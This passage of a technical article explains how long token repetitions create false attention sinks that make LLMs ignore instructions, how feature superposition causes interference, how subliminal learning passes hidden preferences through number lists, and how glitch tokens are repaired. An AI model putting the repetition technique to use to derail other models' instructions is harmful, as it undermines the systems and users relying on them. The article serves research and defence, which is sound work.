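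$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is the direction in which neuron $j$ writes and $\alpha_j$ depends only on the model's weights. In one example from Llama 3.2 1B, this dimension was 8.8 for the first token, while every other dimension was below 2 in size. A single neuron accounts for almost all of the sum in that model, so the output points almost entirely in that neuron's direction.

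The dimension has to be strongly positive in the three Llama-based models that Mao and colleagues examined, but strongly negative in the two Qwen-based models and Ministral 3. A search for large positive inputs would therefore miss the trigger in half of the models.

Mao and colleagues identified the dominant neurons from the models' weights and their activations during normal runs, without ablating anything. In LLaMA-2 7B, they found neurons 7890 and 10411, the same pair that Yona and colleagues had found. In DeepSeek's Llama-based 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, they found neurons 198 and 2427, which are also the sink neurons of Llama 3 8B. Two different methods led to the same few neurons out of more than ten thousand in each layer, which is strong evidence that these neurons produce the massive activations. The match between DeepSeek's model and Llama 3 8B also suggests that DeepSeek's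 additional training left the mechanism in place.

The evidence that a single input dimension controls the attention sink is weaker. Mao and colleagues overwrote that dimension at the first token of Llama 3.2 1B and measured attention in the next layer. The first token kept about 89% of the attention at every value down to −2.5, including values that are normal for other tokens. Its share fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. Since the first token remains a sink even when this dimension has an ordinary value, other dimensions of the vector must also help mark it as one.

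Sun and colleagues also describe the MLP as squaring its input, but their derivation assumes that the curve $g$ leaves the first token's values almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues found this assumption approximately true in only one of six models, LLaMA-2 7B. The disagreement doesn't affect the explanation of repeated tokens, which requires only that a marked token ends up with a very large vector. Normalization and the later attention layers then make that token a sink.

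### Why many copies look like a single token

The first attention layer responds to an unmixed output, and a run of identical tokens can produce one too. If every token that a head attends to has the same vector, the weighted average is that vector, whatever the weights are. RoPE doesn't prevent this because it affects only the scores and not the vectors that the head averages. (GPT-2 is different. It adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so two copies of a word start out with different vectors.)

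A real prompt usually begins with other tokens, such as a start marker and an instruction. These contribute to the average, but their share shrinks as the number of copies grows. Suppose that ten tokens come before the copies and that each of the ten scores 2 points higher than a copy. After softmax, each of these tokens counts as much as $e^2 \approx 7.4$ copies. With $n$ copies, the share of the weight on the ten tokens is

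$$\frac{10\,e^2}{10\,e^2 + n} \approx \frac{74}{74+n}$$

| Copies | Weight on the ten earlier tokens | Weight on the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 100 | 42% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 93% |
| 4,000 | 2% | 98% |

After 4,000 copies, the repeated word's vector makes up 98% of the head's output, so the output is almost the same as it would be for that word alone. If the earlier tokens scored 4 points higher instead of 2, they would still have about 35% of the weight after 1,000 copies. Models with larger gaps between these scores should therefore need more copies before they fail.

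Yona and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take any fixed prefix followed by $n$ copies of a token. As $n$ grows, the model's final vector for the last copy approaches the vector it would compute if that token were the entire input. For a prefix of $k$ tokens, the attention output after one layer differs from that of the lone token by at most

$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where $r$ is the length of the longest vector involved and $\delta$ limits how far apart the attention scores can be. Doubling the number of copies halves this bound. The result extends to the whole network because each further layer can enlarge a difference only by a limited factor.

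The theorem offers an explanation for why the model loses its task. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. If that vector is nearly the same as it would be for the word "cat" alone, the model continues as if "cat" were the whole text, and the instruction has almost no influence.

The theorem doesn't specify how many copies this takes, because the limiting factors could be very large, so Yona and colleagues measured it in LLaMA-2. They used a short prefix followed by up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla". The output of the first attention layer clearly approached the output for the single word.

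### How many copies it takes

Getting the first attention layer close to the single-word output isn't quite enough, since the sink neurons also have to respond. Yona and colleagues report how many repetitions they needed to create a sink in four models (layers are counted from 1 here):

| Model | Repetitions | Layer | Sink neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 3 | 7003 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | 7890, 10411 |
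| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | 7310, 8572 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | 198, 2427 |

The norm of the repeated token's vector after this layer grew with the number of copies until it was similar to the start marker's. In LLaMA-2's later layers, the copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

To show that the sink neurons cause the large norms, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' outputs to zero while the model read 1,200 copies of a word. The norms fell sharply for both the start marker and the repeated word, and the same happened in the other three models. The same neurons therefore produce the large vectors at both the start marker and the repeated word. The experiment did not measure whether the model went back to its task.

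In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not create sinks. The theorem implies that with enough copies these words should also come to resemble a lone first token, and nearly all of LLaMA-2's vocabulary develops massive activations in the first position. These words may need more copies than Yona and colleagues tried, or more than fit into the model's context window. The researchers leave the question open and suggest that other factors are involved.

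### Different words with the same effect

The tokens don't have to be identical. In LLaMA-2, a single head in the first layer is often enough to mark a token, and different heads mark different groups of tokens. If all the tokens in a short text belong to the same group, that group's head can keep enough attention on the current token to mark it, even though it can also attend to other tokens.

In one case, two different tokens had norms of 18.4 and 16.5 after the second layer's MLP. The token with the norm of 18.4 was in the first position, where a large norm is normal, but the other token's norm should have been much smaller. A filter that looks only for repeated words would miss such inputs. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often these combinations make the model produce a wrong answer, so a large norm is only a reason to test further.

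They also say that this behaviour of the first attention layer was specific to LLaMA-2. Kiya and colleagues' experiments suggest that self-attention at the first position matters in several model families, but they don't show that other models have the same groups of tokens.

### Holding the sink neuron at its ordinary value

Setting the sink neurons to zero would also remove the normal sink at the start of the text. Yona and colleagues therefore designed a patch that leaves the first token alone. While the model reads the prompt, the patch records the sink neuron's value at the second token, where no sink should form, and copies it to every later position. During generation, it gives each new token the same value. In the published code for LLaMA-2, the patch changes only neuron 7890, and only one of the two numbers the MLP multiplies to produce that neuron's output.

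Yona and colleagues show examples in which the patched models kept repeating the word. These examples are the best evidence that false sinks contribute to the failure, because the patch doesn't change how much the prompt is diluted. However, they give no success rate for the patch.

They also ran five standard benchmarks with and without the patch:

| Model | Largest loss (points) | Largest gain (points) |
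|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | −1.83 | +0.26 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | −0.18 | +0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | −1.11 | none |

Yona and colleagues call these changes negligible, which seems fair for LLaMA-2. But Mistral lost 0.48 to 1.11 points on each of the five benchmarks, which looks less like chance. One possible reason is that models also form useful sinks at full stops and line breaks. Sun and colleagues found that such tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and develop massive activations much as first tokens do. A patch that holds every later position at an ordinary value would interfere with these sinks too. The benchmark results don't include Llama 3.

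The patch also relies on the second token being ordinary. If a prompt had no start marker and began with two copies of the same word, the second copy would already look like a first token. The patch would then record a sink value and spread it throughout the text. A developer could avoid this by recording the value once from normal text and reusing it.

The patch also cannot prevent the dilution. The theorem still applies to the patched network, so with enough copies of the token, the state at the last position approaches that of a lone token, even without a massive activation. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the patch doesn't fully fix the underlying weakness.

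### Evidence from newer models

Yona and colleagues experimented on four models from 2023 and 2024, but the components that the failure depends on also exist in later models. Sun and colleagues found that 99.93% of the vocabulary develops massive activations in the first position in Qwen3 8B and 14B, both from 2025. Mao and colleagues found the same kind of trigger in a version of Ministral 3 from December 2025. Neither group tested whether a long repetition makes these models lose their task.

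Kiya and colleagues come closer, although their newest model is Llama 3.2 3B from 2024. They gave it sequences of 64 tokens without a start marker. When all 64 were the same, every position had massive activations, and attention was spread over all the copies, so no single position became a sink. When they put a different word in the third position, the two copies before it had massive activations, while those after it mostly did not. This fits the idea that an unmixed attention output sets off the mechanism. Even a few dozen copies after the different word, its effect on the attention output was evidently still large enough to matter.

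Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B behaved similarly. The effect was weaker in Mistral and weakest in Pythia 1B, where it also depended more on the words chosen.

Much shorter repetitions also affect models, but probably for other reasons. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times, started a new sentence, and measured the probability of the same noun there. In Qwen2.5-14B, the average probability fell from 22% after 3 copies to 6.5% after 30. In the three models that Wang tested without starting a new sentence, the probability rose with more copies and then levelled off.

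Wang reports a significant drop in all 13 models, but measures it from each noun's highest probability at any number of copies, including 30, to its probability after 30 copies. The drop can therefore never be negative, which makes a significant result almost inevitable. The average curves, which turned downwards in 12 of the 13 models, are more convincing.

Wang doesn't claim that attention sinks cause this effect. Two of the models that showed it were versions of ModernBERT, which processes text in both directions. No token in ModernBERT is limited to attending to itself, so the mechanism in LLaMA-2 can't explain the effect there. Thirty copies is also far fewer than the 450 needed in LLaMA-1.

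Repeating Yona and colleagues' experiment on a current open model would be fairly simple. Mao and colleagues identify the right layer as the one whose MLP output at the first token has a value that is both above 100 and more than ten times the median. A developer could then place 10, 100, 1,000 and more copies of a word after a normal instruction and record the norm of the last copy after that layer. Repeating the test with the same number of varied words would control for length. If the norm approaches that of the first token and the model then stops following the instruction, the developer could hold the sink neuron at its ordinary value to test whether the false sink is the cause. A model designed to have weaker sinks may have no such layer, in which case the developer would have to look for dilution of the prompt alone.

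## How overlapping features make a combination trigger something unrelated

A combination of words might cause a failure even if the model learned every token well and the text contains no repetition. Because of superposition, several ordinary words can together activate a feature that has nothing to do with the text.

### More features than dimensions

A space with $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $d$. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, so that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too.

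Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, and the dot product of $h$ with that column is the feature's reading. A negative $b$ works as a threshold because the ReLU then sets weak readings to zero.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network that had to represent five features in only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. These directions overlap, but rare features seldom occur together. If features occur independently and each is present in 10% of inputs, any two occur together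 in only 1%, so an error that requires both adds little to the training loss.

### Five features in a plane

Suppose a model represents five features as directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around a circle. An active feature produces a reading on each other feature equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Feature 1 produces a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 on its neighbours, features 2 and 5, and cos 144° = −0.81 on features 3 and 4. When several features are active, their contributions add up. Suppose also that the model treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

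| Active features | Reading on feature 1 | Outcome for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Detected |
| 2 | 0.31 | Correctly ignored |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | Detected although absent |
| 3 and 4 | −1.62 | Correctly ignored |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | Missed |
| 1, 3 and 4 | −0.62 | Missed |

The two neighbours together set off feature 1, though neither does so alone. The two far features together contribute −1.62, which more than cancels the 1.00 from feature 1 itself. Even one far feature is enough to hide feature 1.

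The error for features 2 and 5 is worse than the table suggests. They are 144 degrees apart, so each lowers the other's reading to 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The model therefore detects a feature that is absent and misses both features that are present. If feature 2 stood for legal language, feature 5 for cooking and feature 1 for birds, the model would detect only birds in a catering contract. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would remove the false detection of birds, but the model would still miss the legal language and cooking. The sum of the two vectors points in the same direction as feature 1, so a later layer that receives only this sum can't distinguish the pair from a weaker version of feature 1.

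### How real models differ from the pentagon

The example assumes that features are either absent or fully present, all with the same strength, and that they occur independently. It also packs them far more tightly than a language model would. In a space with $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.016$, so one active feature barely affects another. Contributions from several active features have random signs and partly cancel. With $k$ active features, their combined effect on an absent feature is typically around $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is about 0.16 for 100 active features.

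A threshold of 0.5 is then 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that any particular absent feature exceeds it is about 0.07%. But a model with 32,768 features would still have about 22 false detections. This is a rough estimate, because training doesn't place features at random.

One reason features overlap is that the overlap can be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that small networks arrange correlated features according to how often they occur together, both in synthetic data and in internet text. If feature 1 usually accompanies features 2 and 5, a reading of 0.62 for feature 1 when the other two are present is a reasonable guess and makes the network more accurate. The guess is wrong only in the unusual text that has features 2 and 5 without feature 1.

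Features that never occur together may overlap more harmfully. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a toy network on two sets of 100 features and never activated features from both sets at once. The overlaps between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Training does little to prevent such overlaps, because they do no harm unless features from both sets are active together. A prompt that combines two topics that never appeared together in training could therefore cause features to hide one another, as features 3 and 4 hide feature 1. Olah and colleagues describe their note as very preliminary, so this result is tentative.

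### Interference in a very small language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a clear case of interference in a trained transformer. The model has one layer and 2.9 million parameters, so the authors could calculate how strongly each input token directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The token "IN" raises the score of "utions" more than any other, yet "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection can only make predictions on that text worse. The authors attribute it to the model's 4,096 tokens having to share a residual stream of 256 dimensions.

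The model still works because other signals outweigh the unwanted ones. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", it correctly predicts "E", although none of the three paths to the output ranks "E" first. The direct path from the input favours " Mrs", attention favours "ely" and the MLP favours "ATION". "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high.

To see how much interference matters overall, researchers rewrote the model as about 331 million separate connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least influence on the output raised prediction error by only 0.01 nats. The most influential connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and the strongest helpful ones had at least ten times the influence of any harmful one.

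Training evidently keeps interference out of the places where it would affect ordinary text. But averages over ordinary text are a poor guide to unusual text, which may lack the signals that normally outweigh a harmful connection. Automated searches can also find strings that change a model's behaviour, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one of the causes.

### Unrelated features that interfere

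In larger models, researchers can't check every connection, so they look at pairs of features. In *Signal in the Noise* (2025; published at ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features each. They measured interference as the cosine between two features' directions, and relatedness by comparing the features' labels. They chose 180 target features in Pythia and 480 in GPT-2. For each target, they strengthened an unrelated feature while the model processed a sentence, and measured whether the model's predictions moved towards words associated with the target.

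The predictions moved, and they moved further when the two directions overlapped more, even after Gong and colleagues controlled for the similarity of the labels. The effect was much weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia. Steering instead with gradients from the words that activate the unrelated feature had about ten times the effect but depended much less on the overlap. The overlap between autoencoder directions is therefore only part of the explanation.

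Artificially strengthening a feature can also push it well beyond the level a few words would produce. When Gong and colleagues changed the input text instead, the differences were small. In Llama 3.1 70B, text associated with strongly interfering features brought place names into the top 30 predictions in 28.2% of cases, compared with 24.5% for random text. The corresponding figures for numbers in Llama 3.1 8B were 31.9% for text with strong interference, 32.9% for text with weak interference and 30.6% for random text. Interference may affect predictions in these models, but this experiment gives little reason to think it often ruins an answer.

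The pairs may also be more related than their labels suggest. Gong and colleagues collected 459,229 strongly overlapping pairs that had dissimilar labels and appeared in both small models. They asked two language models to look for indirect links, and at least one found a plausible link in 27.7% of the pairs. In one pair where neither model found a link, Gong and colleagues suspected one between Beethoven and suffering, because texts about him often mention his deafness.

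In a stricter test, GPT-5-mini had to choose the more related of two feature pairs, one strongly overlapping and one weakly overlapping. The labels within each pair were equally dissimilar. It chose the strongly overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. If it always identified a real link and otherwise picked at random, about 29% of the strongly overlapping pairs would have a real link ($2 \times 0.643 - 1 = 0.286$), close to the 27.7% from the other test. So perhaps a quarter to a third of these pairs reflect associations that a reader could understand. The rest could be accidental overlap, associations too obscure for GPT-5-mini, or badly labelled features.

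### Scrambled text and pure noise

If unrelated words produce false readings, scrambled text should activate more features than normal text. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, found this in Pythia-160M. They cut texts into chunks of 30, 10, 6, 2 or 1 words and shuffled them. Smaller chunks activated more features. Shuffling single words had the largest effect at layer 9, where the model activated an average of 81 more features than for the original texts.

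Interference would produce this result, but there is a simpler explanation. The autoencoders learned to describe activations from normal text, so they may need more features to approximate unfamiliar activations, whether or not the model uses those features.

Suresh and colleagues gave a vision transformer 1.3 million images of random noise and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They looked for real photographs that activated the same features. Many features each responded to one coherent subject, although the autoencoders had never received activations from a real photograph. For some of these features, adding the feature's direction to the activations of 32 neutral images made the model classify all 32 as that subject.

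Coherent features alone would be weak evidence that the model had learned them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores on trained language models and on ones with random weights. The change in classification is better evidence, because it shows that the vision model responds to these directions. We don't yet know whether meaningless text would activate equally coherent concepts in a language model.

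Suresh and colleagues also connected features to wrong outputs in a language model. They asked Gemma 2B to summarize 1,006 articles, and another model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The features active at layer 11 while Gemma read an article predicted about 27% of the variation in these scores. Setting the ten most predictive features to zero lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72.

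Some of this improvement could be regression to the mean, because the worst quarter was chosen using the same score. Suppressing ten random features instead would show how much. The articles were also ordinary text, so the features may have been active because they were relevant to the text rather than because of interference.

### Numbers that raise the probability of animals

The vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens can also overlap. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025) proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* that this overlap makes some tokens "entangled", so that raising the probability of one also raises that of the other.

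Suppose the output vectors for "owl" and "087" each have length 1, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.2. If the model moves its final activation 10 units in the direction of "owl", the logit for "owl" rises by 10 and the logit for "087" rises by 2. The probability of "087" then grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ relative to that of a token whose vector is perpendicular to "owl".

Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5 7B that it loved owls, asked for its favourite animal and looked for the number with the highest probability. When they instead told the model that it loved the number 087, the probability of "owl" rose from 1%, making it one of the five most likely answers. With the number 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

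Entanglement between tokens may partly explain subliminal learning. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model that trains on the lists comes to prefer owls too. On this account, the teacher writes numbers entangled with "owl" slightly more often, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl" in the student. Excluding low-probability tokens from the lists reduced the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano from 60% to about 28%, which suggests that such tokens contribute to subliminal learning but don't fully explain it.

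Later results suggest that overlapping output vectors play a smaller part. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested 18 animals with 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1. The cosine between an animal's and a number's output vectors only weakly predicted how much the number made the model favour the animal. The average correlation was 0.188 in the 8B model, which accounts for about 3.5% of the variation, and 0.108 in the 70B model.

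Velmurugan also copied the activation at the answer position from a prompt with one number into a prompt with another. Halfway through the 70B model, the answer mostly followed the copied activation, with a coefficient of 0.773, where 1 would mean complete control. Halfway through the 8B model, the coefficient was 0.038. This shows when the information that decides the answer reaches the answer position, but not how a number makes a particular animal a more likely answer.

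In two small Qwen3 models, which split numbers into digits, three-digit numbers showed no positive association with the animals. Averaging the scores over each number's tokens gave a correlation of 0.233 in the larger model, but this came from a difference between short and long numbers. Among numbers of the same length, the correlation was −0.032. If Qwen2.5 also splits numbers into digits, the "23" in Zur and colleagues' experiment was two tokens, and overlap between two single output vectors can't fully explain the cats.

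Other work questions the role of entanglement in training. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), the transfer depends on a small number of places in the data where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens, and doesn't need entanglement across the whole vocabulary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training only the student's input embeddings strengthened the effect, while training only its output matrix had no comparable effect. This is some evidence against an explanation based on output vectors.

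*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes subliminal learning as noisy and highly dependent on context. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to it. The effect appeared when these matrices were active only at the tokens of the chat template, which marks the turns of a conversation, and disappeared when they were active at all other tokens instead.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives more support to Zur and colleagues. In its main experiment, overlap between output vectors caused a student model to learn a preference for a token that never counted towards its training loss. The same mechanism was present, but not dominant, when the training data consisted of number sequences. Entanglement therefore seems to be real but is probably a minor cause of the original effect. Most of these objections concern training,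 so they don't explain why a number in a prompt can change a model's favourite animal so much.

### What negative readings do

In the pentagon, a reading of −1.62 on an absent feature is harmless because ReLU turns it into zero. Many current models use SiLU instead, which multiplies $x$ by $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and turns −1.62 into about −0.27. Negative interference can therefore reach later layers.

But negative values can also be useful, for example for grammar. Kong and colleagues studied unusual neurons that give very different values to nearly identical inputs. In Pythia, which uses GELU, the unusual structure was mostly in the negative range, while in OPT, an older model with ReLU, that range had less structure. Removing these neurons' negative values hurt Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of determiners, punctuation and auxiliary verbs more than its predictions of nouns, other verbs and adjectives.

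(Kong and colleagues call these neurons "entangled" because they separate similar inputs. This has nothing to do with entangled tokens.)

A strongly negative value during a failure is therefore not evidence of interference by itself, since the same neuron may need such values to process normal sentences. The results also suggest that interference with these neurons would mostly damage grammar, so if a model suddenly changes the subject to birds, the cause is probably outside these neurons.

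### Telling interference from the alternatives

When a combination of words activates an unrelated feature, there are at least two explanations besides interference. The model may have learned a real association that a human wouldn't expect, or the autoencoder may be reporting a feature that the model doesn't use. The explanations predict different results:

| Test | Interference | Learned association | Faulty autoencoder |
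|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for the words and the triggered concept | Rarely together | Often together | Either |
| Remove the connection and measure the loss on ordinary text | Unchanged or lower | Higher | Unchanged |
| Train the model again from a different random start | Connection changes | Connection returns | Either |
| Remove the feature's direction from the failing run | Output recovers | Output recovers | Output stays wrong |

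Removing the feature's direction is a useful first step because it requires only the trained model. However, it can't distinguish interference from a learned association, and a wrong label can still mislead, as with the "coffee" feature that responded to "coffin".

The test based on the loss comes closest to the definition of interference. The connection from "IN" to "utions" counts as interference by this test because removing it lowers the loss. But many connections help on some tokens and hurt on others, so Turner and colleagues needed a lot of text to measure the average effect of each one, even in a tiny model.

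In toy networks, Olah and colleagues found that the useful connections matched across two random starts while the interference didn't. Retraining a large model to make the same comparison takes too much compute, but comparing two existing models takes less. Gong and colleagues in effect did this when they selected pairs of features that overlap in both Pythia and GPT-2. Accidental overlaps should rarely appear in both models, so the shared pairs look more like associations that both models learned from text. Gong and colleagues also conclude that the structure isn't accidental. The pairs are therefore weaker evidence for the kind of chance interference in the five-feature example.

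For a particular failing prompt, a developer can also check whether the contributions of the words add up. If three words, each placed alone in a neutral sentence, give readings of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.17 on the unwanted feature, overlap predicts a reading of about 0.55 when they appear together. If each word alone gives almost nothing but together they give 1.2, the model is probably responding to the combination itself, like a neuron that responds to "Nobel" followed by "Peace". The sum is only approximate, because adding a word changes how attention divides its weight among the others. The contributions can also add up for a learned association if the model stores it as overlap, so the developer would still need to search the training text or measure the loss.

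## Repairing a finished model

Developers who know which tokens fail can often repair them without retraining the whole model. Four methods do this at different stages of processing. GlitchPatch changes the token numbers that enter the model, GlitchEdit changes the embeddings, GlitchProber corrects activations in the later layers, and GlitchCleaner adds a small set of trained weights to those layers. The fix rate is the share of glitch tokens that pass the tests after a repair, and the regression rate is the share of previously normal tokens that now fail.

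Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers can badly damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,000 examples of correct repetition. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, roughly the score from guessing. The share of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. When Fan, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned the same model in *GlitchCleaner*, its MMLU score fell by only about 4 points, so the damage depends heavily on how the training is done.

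### Correcting the activations

As a repair method, GlitchProber tries to move the MLP values of a glitch token closer to those of normal tokens:

1. Run a sample of normal tokens through the model and record the MLP values in the chosen layers.
2. Find the neurons that are above 1 for more than 99% of these tokens, and the neurons that are never above 1.
3. When a known glitch token appears, add an amount β to each of the usually active neurons and divide each of the usually quiet ones by α.

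The program calculates α and β from the average differences between normal and glitch tokens. A simpler version fixes α at 4 and β at 1.5. With these values, a usually active neuron at 0.2 rises to 1.7, and a usually quiet one at 6 falls to 1.5.

The rule for quiet neurons also includes a neuron that sits at −6 for every normal token, because −6 is below 1. The published algorithm divides the value of every neuron in this group, so it would change a normal −6 to −1.5. This could do harm, because strongly negative values can be useful to a model, but how often it happens is unknown.

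In Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues corrected layers 19 to 28. They left out layers 29 to 31, despite the large differences there, because correcting layers very close to the output made the repair less effective.

GlitchProber repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average across five models, compared with 36.79% for the version with fixed amounts. This is fairly good evidence that the MLP values contribute to the failures. A comparison with equally large changes to other neurons would make this evidence stronger.

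The method needs access to the model's activations while it runs, so only the developers of a closed model can use it on that model. It can also harm other abilities. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 2 lost 3.6 points on MMLU. When Fan and colleagues tested GlitchProber on Yi-6B, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. Their simple implementation also cut Llama 2's speed from 66 tokens per second to 12, but Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 9%, so much of the slowdown seems to depend on the implementation.

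### Editing the embedding

An under-trained token has a poor embedding, so it makes sense to correct the embedding. GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, does this without training. The version they later compared with GlitchPatch mixes the token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, trying different proportions in steps of 0.1. It keeps a mixture only if the token then behaves correctly, and otherwise restores the original embedding.

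This edit requires permission to change the model's weights, but the edited model runs exactly as fast as before. Preparing the edit took an average of 4.3 hours per model on eight A100 graphics processors.

Mixing a token's embedding with those of its neighbours has limits. If the model never learned the token, the embedding's position says little about its meaning, so the neighbours may be unrelated words. Moving the embedding towards them could make the model treat the token as a normal word, but the wrong one. With too much mixing, the model could no longer distinguish the token from its neighbours and would fail to copy it. In models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the token's output score in every context, including texts that don't contain the token.

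### Adding a switchable adapter

GlitchCleaner uses LoRA. Fan and colleagues attach its small trainable matrices to the two MLP projections in the later layers, which adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. For each projection $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their rank (4 here) and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, also 4. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise.

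Fan and colleagues report that training a small adapter repaired 86.88% of glitch tokens in five older models and 95.09% in Llama 3.1 8B. However, they trained the adapter on the same tokens they tested, using the same prompt. The prompt asked the model to repeat the token and supplied the opening words of the answer. The results show that a small adapter can learn the right answers to this request, but they are much weaker evidence that the model can use the token in an ordinary sentence.

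The gate also switches on the adapter for the whole prompt if the prompt contains even one glitch token, so in a long document the adapter changes the calculation for thousands of normal tokens. This happens more often as the list of glitch tokens grows, and Fan and colleagues' list for Gemma 2B has 29,831 entries.

Tang and colleagues describe the method as lossless because the gate stays closed for clean inputs. But Gemma's score on GSM8K fell from 10.99% to 9.33%, while its MMLU score rose from 38.14% to 40.27%. The answers should be identical when the gate is closed, so either some of the questions contained glitch tokens and opened it, or the scores vary between runs for other reasons. The changes were small on average, and Llama 2 ran about 5% slower. The main overhead is training, which took an average of 10.4 hours per model.

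### Why deleting merge rules backfires

All three methods change what happens inside the model. Many companies prefer not to change a model they have already tested, and for them it would be easier to stop the tokenizer from producing the bad token. If the developer deletes the token's merge rule, the tokenizer leaves the text as smaller tokens, which may have appeared more often in the model's training data.

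Tang and colleagues tried this with all the glitch tokens in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, this amounts to about 8,100 repairs and 10,300 new failures. The share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

The new failures arise because longer tokens depend on the deleted rules. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from it. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the tests on a word it used to handle well.

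This problem is probably common, because many under-trained tokens are leftover fragments of longer words, like " TheNitrome", and deleting a fragment's rule affects every text that contains the longer word.

Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules for the token's two parts, and then the rules for the parts of those. Each step broke more normal tokens, but the fix rate didn't improve steadily. In Llama it went from 36.82% to 33.14% and then 37.84%, and in Qwen from 40.73% to 44.23% and then 38.61%. Splitting a token into smaller pieces therefore isn't always better, and the best split has to depend on the token.

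### How well models cope with unusual splits

Replacing a token with smaller ones can only work if the model understands text that the tokenizer would normally split differently. *Broken Tokens?* measured this on a range of benchmarks, splitting the text either at random or into single characters. These are the MMLU scores:

| Model | Normal tokens | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
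| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 68.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 56.6% | 44.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.5% | 43.2% | 30.4% |

Qwen still performs well on single characters, while OLMo's accuracy falls most of the way to the 25% expected from guessing. The results also vary by task. When the text was split at random, Qwen lost 16.8 points on Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to. Llama gained 1.7 points on one of the short-answer tests.

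The effect of unusual splits also depends on the language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that these splits lowered performance by an average of 23.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11.4% in Qwen3 8B and 9.9% in Gemma 3 12B. These are relative losses, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage points above. Performance fell most in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

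Many of the odd tokens in current vocabularies come from languages other than English, which complicates repairs. A method that works well on fragments of English code may do worse on Thai or Abkhaz, so a developer should check the fix rate for each language. Developers who can change the weights could also try LoRA fine-tuning. Ghosh and Jyothi found that LoRA fine-tuning on several different splits made models less sensitive, and that fine-tuning on English alone also helped in other languages.

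Replacing one token changes the input much less than these tests do, because they change how the whole text is split. Even so, the choice of pieces makes a large difference.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a split

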